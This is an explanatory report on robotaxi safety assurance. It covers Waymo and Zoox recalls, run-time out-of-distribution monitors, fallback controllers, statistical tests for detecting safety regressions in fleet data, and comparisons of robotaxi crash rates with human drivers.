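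Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA's recall query will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA has not found that the fix failed, but it could press for a new or wider recall after the query. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. Citations are an incomplete measure because they depend on a camera or a police officer being there.

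### Why the number of later incidents says little

A majority of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it helped, because Waymo's fleet drove far more miles after it than before. The fleet drove about two million miles a week between mid-September and 17 November, or some 18 million in total. In the following year it averaged nearer four million a week. Excluding roughly 15 weeks of school holidays, it drove about 140 million miles in term time before the query opened, nearly eight times as many. If the fix had achieved nothing, almost 90% of the incidents should have come after it. If the actual share was two thirds, the number of incidents per mile had fallen by about three quarters.

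Waymo's reply makes this reading less favourable to the company. If there have been no citations since March, and citations are a fair guide to incidents, most of the later incidents happened in roughly the first four months after the fix. The fleet drove perhaps three times as far in those months as it had while the fault was active. If more than half of all incidents came after the fix, the rate per mile over those months can have fallen by two thirds at most. Later changes would then explain much of the absence of citations since March.

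Austin recorded too few violations to show whether the fix reduced them. The district counted 19 in about twelve and a half weeks before the fix was complete, then five more in roughly six weeks of school. At the old rate, six weeks would have produced about nine, and chance alone would produce five or fewer a little over 10% of the time. This calculation assumes that Waymo's cars met school buses as often as before, but by January the company had expanded its service area in Austin.

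Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" better than people did, but he did not give a violation rate. Koopman compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12%, with a rate of about 1% for the city's other drivers. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi works all day. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 vehicles imply that each car drives 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four times as far as a private car. Adjusting for mileage reduces the difference from twelvefold to about threefold, which still does not support Waymo's claim for the period Koopman studied.

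In its December 2025 *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was running at each incident. With complete answers that also cover the months since, investigators could compare violations per encounter before and after the fix, for each software release. Parents and school officials in Austin cannot make that comparison while the encounter totals remain confidential.

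## How can a running system notice that it is outside the conditions it was tested for?

The evidence in a safety case holds only within the operating conditions the system was tested for, so an autonomous system needs a way to notice when it has left them. A human driver slows down in thick fog without needing a rule, but a robotaxi does so only if its software measures visibility, or something else that fog disturbs, and acts on the result. Engineers call this kind of software a run-time monitor. It works on board while the car drives, whereas fleet-wide statistics take days or weeks to reveal a problem.

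A system can fail to handle an input for several reasons. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. The detector may encounter a Chinese sign, which is outside its operating conditions, or a rare European sign, which is within them but may have appeared in only a few training images. It may also misread a European sign because training failed to teach it that sign. A map check could reveal that the car is outside Europe, but it would not help with either of the European signs.

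### What a car can check as it drives

The simplest monitors compare a measurement with a stated limit. A self-driving car, for example, checks its position against the approved map area, its speed against the maximum and its rain sensor reading against the heaviest rain allowed. Engineers can read and verify such rules line by line. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues built such a check for software that finds the runway in an aircraft's camera images (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026). It accepts an image only if the aircraft's position and tilt fall within a defined approach path. The stated conditions also required clear daylight, but the check does not cover the weather because the image collection has no record of it.

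Many operating conditions have no dedicated sensor. A car usually judges lane markings with learned components, so its check on operating conditions can itself be wrong. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the software wrongly judges a road suitable, drivers may let go when they need to steer. The paper recommends making the check err towards keeping the feature off and comparing readings from different types of sensor.

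Outside information can help if it arrives in time. Waymo uses US National Weather Service alerts to plan for floods, but in May 2026 one of its cars reached a flooded road in Atlanta before any alert had gone out, according to Claims Journal (2026). Waymo told AJC (2026) that the alerts were only one of its inputs, but did not answer the newspaper's question about a flood unrelated to weather, such as one from a burst water main.

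A car also has to check its sensors. Hodge's group mentions blurred cameras, worn mountings that let a sensor vibrate, and a temperature reading in the wrong unit. The car can detect some of these faults in the sensor's own output, such as a loss of sharpness, but can detect others only by comparing sources. If a laser scanner detects a solid object where the camera shows empty road, at least one of them is wrong.

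A system can also check whether its detections are consistent over time, because people and vehicles do not vanish. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the robotaxi firm Zoox reported that, in rare cases, a car at or near a standstill could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. A consistency check could hold the car still until it had accounted for the missing person. Zoox had a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff, but that helps only after a collision.

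The car can also check its own predictions. If it forecasts where the van ahead will be in two seconds, it can measure the error two seconds later without anyone labelling the data. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) applies this idea to recorded driving to detect when the pattern of errors changes. Limiting false alarms more strictly makes detection slower.

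The remaining type of monitor compares the input itself with the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Dario and colleagues use a basic version that measures four properties of each image, including brightness and the number of edges, and rejects the image if any value is extreme compared with the training set. This works for glare or camera noise but is unlikely to detect a strange object in ordinary daylight, so many detectors analyze what happens inside the neural network instead.

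### The Mahalanobis distance

An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to choose a category. Pictures of the same category tend to produce similar features, so they form a cluster. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new picture lies from the nearest cluster, allowing for how widely the features normally vary.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set out the calculation. Before deployment, engineers run the training pictures through the network and compute the average features μ_c for each category c. They also compute a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around those averages and which of them vary together. For a new picture x with features φ(x), the distance to category c is

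d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

and the monitor raises an alarm if the smallest of these distances is above a threshold T. (Strictly, d_c is the square of a distance.) Researchers often set T so that 5% of familiar pictures cause a false alarm.

In a network with only two features, which vary independently, the first might typically stray from its average by 1 unit and the second by 10. A picture that is 5 units off on the first feature scores 5²/1² = 25, while one 5 units off on the second scores 5²/10² = 0.25. The ordinary distance is the same in both cases, but only the first picture is unusual. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes this adjustment for all the features and avoids counting the same deviation twice when two features move together.

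The method assumes that every cluster is bell-shaped and has the same spread. Müller and Hein found that this is badly wrong for many networks. Some pictures produce much smaller feature values, and the monitor tends to accept these pictures whatever they show, sometimes including plain black images. Müller and Hein address this by first dividing each list of features by its own length. For one network, this cut the share of unfamiliar pictures the monitor missed on a difficult test from 58% to 31%.

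### Confidence and disagreement

A monitor that needs less computation uses the network's own confidence. The network gives each category a probability, and the monitor raises an alarm when the highest probability is low. Another option is to train several networks separately and raise an alarm when their answers differ, although the car then has to run all of them.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that none of these methods measures whether an input is unlike the training data. Low confidence may only mean that a familiar scene is ambiguous, as when a distant figure could be walking or cycling. Conversely, a network trained only on cars and trucks may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars. Several such networks could agree on the wrong answer, since none of them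 was trained to recognize dogs.

The Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. When they compared a dog picture with a picture from one of the trained classes, the distance correctly marked the dog as the unfamiliar one 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The network's training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped.

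This is a strong argument against treating any of these scores as a direct test of unfamiliarity. The scores can still help as indirect measures if engineers know how often they fail.

### Miss rates and false alarms

| Test | Monitor | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sets of unfamiliar pictures, average of 44 networks (Müller and Hein) | Model confidence | 52.7% of unfamiliar pictures | 5% of familiar pictures |
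| Same | Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% | 5% |
| Same | Mahalanobis distance with Müller and Hein's remedy | 34.9% | 5% |
| 2,212 synthetic runway images (Dario and colleagues) | Stated conditions, image properties and internal features combined | 52% of images the detector got wrong | 39% of images it got right |

The networks in the first three rows learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Individual results varied widely around the averages. With the remedy, the best network missed 17.7% of unfamiliar pictures. Another missed 1.3% of the pictures in one test set but 46.9% in a harder one. A single miss rate therefore means little without a description of the unfamiliar pictures used in the test.

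In the runway test, each of the three monitors caught between a fifth and a quarter of the detector's errors. Together they caught 48%, so they were mostly finding different errors. But they also rejected many good images. When Dario and colleagues added mild camera noise to the images, the check on image properties caught all of the detector's errors, because it rejected 99.8% of all images. The researchers conclude that such monitors still interrupt the system too often for safety-critical use.

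These results apply only roughly to a robotaxi. The unfamiliar pictures in a benchmark usually come from a separate collection, while a street can become unfamiliar gradually as the rain gets heavier. A threshold that gives 5% false alarms in one city may give far more in another. Li and colleagues found that choosing the best features for detecting one kind of unfamiliar picture made it harder to detect other kinds. But a car has video and several types of sensor, which should help. The benchmarks are better evidence of how these methods fail than of how often a particular car would miss something.

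### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better monitor would produce mostly false alarms, because unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose that 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a monitor catches 95% of these while raising a false alarm on 1% of the rest. In a million scenes, it would catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so just under 1% of its alarms would be genuine.

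If each scene lasts one second, a million scenes are about 278 hours of driving, with a false alarm every 100 seconds. With the average figures for Müller and Hein's improved method, those scenes would produce 65 genuine alarms and about 50,000 false ones.

For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Acting only when two monitors agree could achieve this if their errors were independent. Two monitors like the one in the example would then give about 90 genuine alarms and 100 false ones per million scenes. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, since low sun that confuses one camera-based monitor may well confuse another. Waiting for several alarms in a row has the same drawback, and it also delays braking.

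### What the car does about an alarm

A car that made an emergency stop every 100 seconds would be useless and probably dangerous, so the response has to depend on how reliable the alarm is and how bad it would be to ignore it. The mildest response is to slow down and leave more room, which does little harm if the alarm is false. The car can also ask remote staff for help, but every request takes up their attention, and a fast-moving car may not have time to wait for an answer. The strongest response is the fallback, usually a stop. Leaving the approved map area might justify a fallback by itself, because that check is seldom wrong, while an odd brightness reading might justify only caution until another check also raises an alarm.

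A system can identify a hazard and still respond too weakly. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems.

Waymo first responded, on the same day, by narrowing the operating conditions. It used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This is often the safest response, because the car never encounters the hazard, but it depends on someone predicting where the hazard will be. The storm in Atlanta a month later developed too quickly for that.

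### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can test a learned driving system, but they can rarely prove that it will always act safely. One solution is to pair it with a much simpler controller, for example one that only brakes to a stop in its lane. The learned controller drives until a check fails, and then a switch hands control to the simple controller. Engineers often call this a simplex architecture. They need to verify only the checks, the switch and the simple controller, which are small enough to analyse thoroughly.

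*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) expresses the requirement for an automatic emergency brake as EB(S) ⊆ S. S is the "safety envelope", the set of situations known to be safe, and EB is the effect of the braking manoeuvre. The formula means that if the car is inside the envelope when braking starts, braking must not take it outside.

The switch therefore has to happen early. At 40 mph a car covers nearly 18 metres a second. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 36 metres to stop. If thick smoke cuts visibility to 20 metres, a backup that brakes only once an obstacle is visible will hit it. The car has to slow down when visibility drops, before any obstacle appears. It needs even more distance on a wet road. Rueß and Burton count uncertainty about the envelope itself among the unsolved problems.

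The proof also depends on the information the backup receives. If both controllers rely on the same camera software and that software misses a fire engine, verifying the braking program does not help.

Stopping is not always safe. During a storm in Atlanta, an empty Waymo car stopped on a flooded road and got stuck there (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*). A passenger in another car told AJC that the car got stuck while trying to pull over into a flooded church car park. In November, several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A stationary car can also block an ambulance, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. A backup system that has to find a safe place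 to stop needs a lot of information about its surroundings, which makes it harder to keep simple.

### Zoox and the smoke

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) gives Zoox's account of an empty robotaxi that drove into heavy smoke in Las Vegas on 20 June 2026. The smoke hid an active fire scene that had no traffic cones around it. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. Remote staff then guided it as it reversed, and the firefighters put cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox identified no injuries.

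Zoox concluded that its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations, particularly at emergency scenes. All 105 of its driverless cars on public roads had the defect, which was in software it had been releasing since 23 April. Its safety committee decided on a recall on 7 July, and NHTSA received the first version of the filing the next day. By then Zoox had strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires, but the new software was not ready. It reached the cars on 15 July, 25 days after the event. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reported the recall on 17 July, after the cars had received the update.

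The car reacted only after it had entered the scene. Neither Zoox's testing before release nor the car's onboard systems had dealt with the problem in time. Zoox found no similar events in its records, but this is weak evidence that the fault was rare, because a fleet of 105 cars seldom comes across a burning building. Other firms had similar trouble. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that NHTSA's head had already complained of driverless cars entering emergency scenes and failing to recognise smoke and flares.

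Zoox describes its update as an improvement to an existing ability to detect heavy smoke, so the software may have been trained on smoke and still handled this case badly. If so, a monitor that flags only unfamiliar inputs could have missed it.

### Familiar scenes handled wrongly

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, ran a common object detector on everyday photographs similar to its training data, and it found only 64.3% of the people in them. They then tested whether three monitors for unfamiliar inputs could tell the photographs with a missed person from those in which the detector had found everyone. The monitors scored between 52.5 and 54.3 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfection scores 100.

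Their own monitor scored 92.9. It learned from examples of the detector's successes and failures, and it compares the detector's internal features with those of a second, general-purpose vision network. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector missed 15.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted, down from 35.7% without a monitor. In pictures of rain, snow and fog, the miss rate fell only from 33.9% to 28.6%. The car would have to run the second network, and the researchers have not yet measured the delay this adds.

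A monitor like this is useful, but it covers only perception. In July 2026, Waymo recalled its software because cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: a car might fail to recognise the zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. A perception monitor might catch the first fault, but not the second.

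Waymo's school-bus fault was also a problem of priorities. An on-board rule against moving off while the bus's stop arm was out could have prevented it, but only if an engineer had thought of the rule beforehand.

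## How can fleet data show whether a system has become less safe?

Fleet records can reveal dangers that no engineer thought of, but only after a car has encountered them. A single event often doesn't show how common a problem is. A car that brakes hard for a blowing plastic bag may do so only once or every time it encounters one. Finding out which requires counting such events over a known distance.

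### What the cars report

Crashes are rare, so a fleet also needs to log milder events, including near misses, hard braking, broken traffic rules, fallbacks and requests for help from remote staff. Complaints from outside matter too, because a car cannot log a mistake that its software does not recognise. For example, if the software overlooks a bus's stop arm and the car drives past it, the car will not log a violation.

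An incident count is hard to interpret without knowing how far the vehicles drove. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared incidents involving self-driving cars with the miles such cars drove in California. The count rose very slightly over the years while the rate per mile fell, but neither trend was statistically significant. Miles are not always the right measure of exposure, as the school bus violations showed.

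A change in which crashes must be reported can look like a change in safety. US firms have to report crashes involving automated cars to NHTSA, and at first this included almost any physical contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), notes that an amendment in June 2025 set minimum levels of damage for reporting. A drop in reports after that date is therefore not evidence of better driving.

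*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) shows that tows, which researchers often treat as a sign of a serious crash, can be misleading in the same data. Firms collect any automated car that cannot resume driving itself, however light the damage. As a result, only the automated car was towed in 791 of the reported crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in just 159. When Jang counted every tow, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. No reversing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

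The firms' written descriptions should also be read with caution. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle hit the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's answer matched in only 7 of them. Its answers tended to follow the operator's framing of the crash.

### Which recordings to upload

A car with several cameras and laser scanners produces far more data than a firm can practically upload and study, so the software has to select what to save. Much of this selection can be triggered by specific events. The car might save the half minute around a collision, a hard brake, an alarm from a run-time monitor or a call to remote staff. Engineers can also add a trigger for a new concern, such as horses on the road.

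Triggered recordings help engineers find faults, but they distort estimates of how common events are. To correct this, the fleet can upload a small random sample of ordinary driving, and analysts can weight each recording by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose the fleet keeps every minute that contains a hard brake and a random one in 1,000 of the other minutes. If reviewers find a missed pedestrian in 30 of the hard-brake minutes and 2 of the others, they would estimate that the whole fleet had 30 + 2 × 1,000 = 2,030 such minutes.

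Nearly all of the estimated misses come from the ordinary minutes, as expected, since a car does not brake for someone it has not seen. But that part of the estimate rests on two recordings and could easily be several times too high or too low. A larger random sample would make it more precise but would require uploading many more recordings of uneventful driving.

### Testing whether the streets have changed

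The random sample also allows a test for distribution shift. This fleet-level test compares thousands of scenes with the training data, so it can detect changes too slight to make any single scene look odd. A run-time monitor could miss such changes because it checks one scene at a time.

For example, 70% of the training scenes might show dry roads by day, 20% dry roads at night, 8% rain and 2% roadworks. A sample of 10,000 recent scenes should then contain about 7,000, 2,000, 800 and 200 of these. Suppose it contains 6,900, 1,980, 820 and 300. The chi-squared test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the four groups:

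1.4 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 50 = 52.1

If nothing had changed, the total would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time, so the mix of scenes has almost certainly shifted. Nearly all of the total comes from roadworks, so the engineers know to look there.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is useful for measurements that do not fall into groups, such as brightness or the Mahalanobis distance. For each possible value, it compares the share of old scenes below that value with the share of new scenes below it, and takes the largest gap. With 10,000 old scenes and 10,000 new ones, chance alone produces a gap above 1.9 percentage points about 5% of the time.

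Both tests become too sensitive in a large fleet. In a sample of a million scenes, a rise in roadworks from 2% to 2.05% would be statistically significant in the chi-squared test, so engineers also have to decide how large a change matters. The tests also assume that scenes are independent, but a hundred scenes from one car on one afternoon are nearly identical.

A shift in the inputs does not show that the car has become less safe, since it may handle roadworks well. Testing only the inputs can also miss a decline in safety. A software release caused the school bus violations while the buses stayed the same, so such a test would not have detected the problem.

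### An indicator with a threshold

To learn about safety, the firm has to count what the car does and connect the count to a claim in the safety case. For example, if the claim is that the car gives way to pedestrians in good time, a suitable indicator could be the number of close passes, in which the car and a pedestrian cross the same spot less than one second apart. Suppose earlier releases produced one close pass per million miles, which was acceptable under the safety case.

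The firm then sets a threshold before it sends out the next release. If that release produces 15 or more close passes in its first nine million miles, the firm withdraws the claim and stops relying on the release until engineers have reviewed it.

At the old rate, nine million miles would produce an average of nine close passes, but the actual number will vary by chance. If the events are independent, the probability of exactly k of them is e⁻⁹9ᵏ/k!, the Poisson distribution. The probabilities for 15 or more add up to about 4%, which is the chance of a false alarm. If the new release has doubled the rate, the average is 18, and the chance of at least 15 is about 79%.

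The test therefore misses a doubling about one time in five. Lowering the threshold to 13 would catch 91% of doublings but raise the false alarm rate to 12%. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If the new release is 20% worse, the original test raises an alarm only about 13% of the time, and detecting such a change more reliably requires more miles.

The test would have taken four and a half weeks at the two million miles a week that NHTSA gave for Waymo's fleet in October 2025. A year later, El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gave a figure of 50 million miles a quarter, or about 3.8 million a week, so the test would now take a little over two weeks.

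### Why no version gets a verdict on deaths

For rarer events, the test still needs nine expected events, so it takes many more miles. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for US drivers, it takes 750 million.

| Event | Rate per million miles | Miles for nine expected events | At 2 million miles a week | At 50 million miles a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass (the example above) | 1 | 9 million | 4.5 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
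| Waymo crash with any injury | 0.67 | 13 million | 6.7 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| Waymo crash in which any airbag deploys | 0.29 | 31 million | 16 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Waymo crash with a serious injury or death | 0.011 | 810 million | 7.8 years | 4.1 years |
| Death, at the human rate | 0.012 | 750 million | 7.2 years | 3.8 years |

The last row understates the mileage needed for any firm whose cars are safer than human drivers. If robotaxis kill people a tenth as often as human drivers do, the test needs 7.5 billion miles, or more than 37 years at the current pace. A bigger fleet would cover the miles sooner. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report that Waymo wants to grow its fleet fivefold from about 4,000 cars. At five times the current mileage, the fleet would drive 750 million miles in nine months.

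Even nine months is a long time for a software release to stay in use. At the fleet's current rate of driving, a release used for four weeks covers just enough miles to test for a doubling of injury crashes. At the human fatality rate, about 0.2 deaths would be expected over that distance. The firm replaces each version before there is any useful evidence about the worst harms it might cause, so it has to argue that the newest version is no worse than earlier ones.

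Pooled results are a poor test of that argument because they can hide a recent rise in risk. If a new release doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes for four weeks, adding those miles to the 271 million already in Waymo's published total would change the headline figure from 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers to 81%, which would look like a rounding difference.

### Looking at the data every week

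The 4% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. At the current pace, a firm that repeats the nine-million-mile test on fresh data will run it about 22 times a year, with about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. A firm with 20 such indicators should expect nearly one false alarm per round on average. Checking the running total each week with an ordinary test also raises the chance of a false alarm, because random variation can cross the test's threshold at any check.

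Sequential tests allow for repeated looks from the start. The best known, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, asks at each moment how much better one explanation fits the data than the other. Here, the explanations are that the rate is still one close pass per million miles and that it has doubled. After n events in m million miles, the score is

L = n ln 2 − m

Each close pass adds 0.69 to the score, and each million miles driven subtracts 1. With the same error rates as before, the firm raises the alarm if the score reaches 2.98, clears the release if it falls to −1.52, and keeps counting while the score is between the two.

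Twelve close passes in the first five million miles give a score of 3.3, so the alarm comes well before nine million miles. Five close passes in the same distance give a score of −1.53, which clears the release. If the rate has doubled, the test takes an average of five or six million miles to reach a decision.

Wald's test stops once it reaches a decision, but a release that passes can still perform badly months later. For continuous monitoring, engineers can use a variant called CUSUM (cumulative sum), which never lets the score fall below zero, so several good months cannot hide a bad fortnight. A CUSUM left running will eventually raise a false alarm, so engineers choose the threshold according to how often they can tolerate one.

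Sequential tests save time, but they are still slow when events are rare. To detect a death rate twice that of human drivers, Wald's test would need more than 400 million miles on average, or over two years of driving at the current pace. A firm does not always have to wait for statistics, because the recording of one event can be enough to identify a fault. Zoox, for example, recalled its software after one car drove into smoke.

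### Near misses in place of crashes

Near misses are an attractive measure of safety because they are much more common than crashes. They also let engineers study a dangerous situation before it injures someone. If the ratio of near misses to crashes were constant, a firm could calculate the number of crashes from the number of near misses.

Published crash data give good reason to doubt that the share of injury crashes that are serious is fixed. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the same distance, and 58 of those (one in 18) would have involved a serious injury or death. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes, of which 3 (one in 61) were that serious. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones, which errs on the side of caution. But a different system, or a later version of the same one, could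 have a worse ratio than people do.

Minor and serious incidents also differ in type. Teoh and colleagues examined 736 incidents, including 94 reversing crashes and 36 in which one vehicle hit another side-on. Only 7 of the reversing crashes were serious enough that a reasonable person might have reported them to the police, compared with 26 of the side-on crashes. A count of every contact would mainly measure how well the cars avoid scrapes, and an improvement there could hide worse performance at junctions.

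Some researchers avoid the fixed ratio by fitting a curve to the closest near misses and extending it to the point of collision. This still assumes that crashes are the extreme end of the process that produces near misses. That assumption fits a car that detects a pedestrian late and brakes hard, but it may not fit a car that never detects the pedestrian. The choice of indicator can also change how the car drives. If engineers get into trouble whenever hard braking increases, they may tune the car to brake more gently, even when it should brake hard.

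A sudden increase in near misses after a release is a good reason to investigate, whatever their exact link to crashes, but a steady count is much weaker evidence that the risk of a fatal crash has stayed the same.

### How robotaxis compare with human drivers

Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage to compare crash rates. Its own analysis compares the crashes it reports to NHTSA with police records from the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive. It also accounts for the roughly one in three injury crashes that human drivers never report.

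Teoh and colleagues worked independently of Waymo but used its mileage and the firms' crash descriptions. The three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. They then compared Waymo's crash rate with the rate of police-reported crashes in the surrounding urban areas, excluding freeways.

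The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims for Waymo's cars with those for human-driven cars, including newer ones with modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results.

| Study | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer with a serious injury or death |
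| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021–2024 | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes (95% interval 60% to 75%); 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims; 86% and 90% against newer cars |

Three methods with different weaknesses all show large reductions, so one bad assumption is unlikely to explain them. Waymo quotes Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, who says the consistency across locations strengthens the results.

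Jang's study instead compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which requires no mileage data and so can include every US operator. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was also much smaller. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car was in front about eight times as often as it was behind. These findings are consistent with the lower crash rates, but the mix of crash types cannot show how often the cars crash.

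The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction because estimates of the human crash rate differ. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The figure in Teoh's study is 1.27, or about 1.9 after the same correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below its estimate for human drivers but only about 64% below Teoh's corrected figure. Teoh's study area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, so its figure probably understates the risk on the dense streets Waymo uses. Still, an adjustment this large needs independent checking.

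Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a crash is less likely to injure anyone when one of the vehicles is empty. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Jang attributes about 42% of the difference in crash severity between driverless and human-driven cars to empty vehicles. In Teoh's data, 33% of all Waymo's crashes involved a known or possible injury, compared with 45% when someone was in the car. Scaling up Waymo's injury rate by the same ratio would leave it about 74% below the human rate, rather than 81%. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also down by 82%. This is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain most of the benefit.

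Critics also object to the average-driver benchmark because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two stricter standards. Waymo sometimes uses an imaginary driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road, while Koopman prefers a "careful and competent" driver who also slows down when a scene looks chaotic. These standards are suited to judging how well a car ought to drive. The average driver is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries the service has prevented. A crash rate for careful drivers would also be hard to calculate, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

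A report by Impact NYC, quoted in Miller's newsletter Changing Lanes, found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's existing taxis and ride-hail cars but a significantly higher rate of serious and fatal ones. Miller calls the claim wrong. By Waymo's count there have been about three such crashes, and with the same underlying risk, chance alone could have produced anywhere from one to nine. With so few crashes, the comparison can easily change with the definition of "serious".

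The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the data but grants that analysis from outside the company would be more credible. Teoh's IIHS study has since provided some of that analysis, but it also shows how little outsiders can learn about changes over time. Waymo's crash rate in the study fell by about a third, from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. With only 63 crashes in the two years, a fall that large would happen by chance roughly one time in ten even if the underlying rate had not changed.

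IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data collection system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Teoh's group wants every firm to report its mileage by month and location. To test whether an update made the cars less safe, outsiders would also need to know which software version the cars were running during those miles.

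### A good average and a new fault

On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two recalls, one because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and the other because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier.

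Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that at least eight cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but a few days later three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. If the update had no effect, about three such incidents would be expected between the update and the recall. These numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, because even if the update had halved the rate, there would still be about a one in six chance of three or more incidents.

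This is all consistent with Waymo's low crash rate. The fleet drove about 20 million miles between 1 October and 6 November, and it would normally have around 14 injury crashes over that distance. Even if one in ten of the eight lane incidents had injured someone, they would have added less than one crash to that total. Waymo's published comparison also covers only surface streets, so it excludes mistakes on freeways.

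An average over all driving weights each situation by how often it leads to a crash, so a rare situation can become much more dangerous without moving the average, especially while the cars are getting better at common ones, such as crossing junctions. To notice the change, the firm has to divide failures at closed lanes by the number of closed lanes its cars encounter, separately for each release. Waymo had reason to watch this rate closely after its July recall over freeway construction zones.

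## How is a learned system changed in the field without breaking what already worked?

Once fleet data reveals a fault, the firm has to correct it without losing abilities its cars already had. Waymo's recall over police hand signals is a useful example. It began with a collision in which a car obeyed an officer directing traffic, but its view of the officer was then briefly blocked, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. A firm with such a fault would normally go through the steps below, though Waymo's engineers may have worked differently in detail.

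### From one collision to the whole fleet

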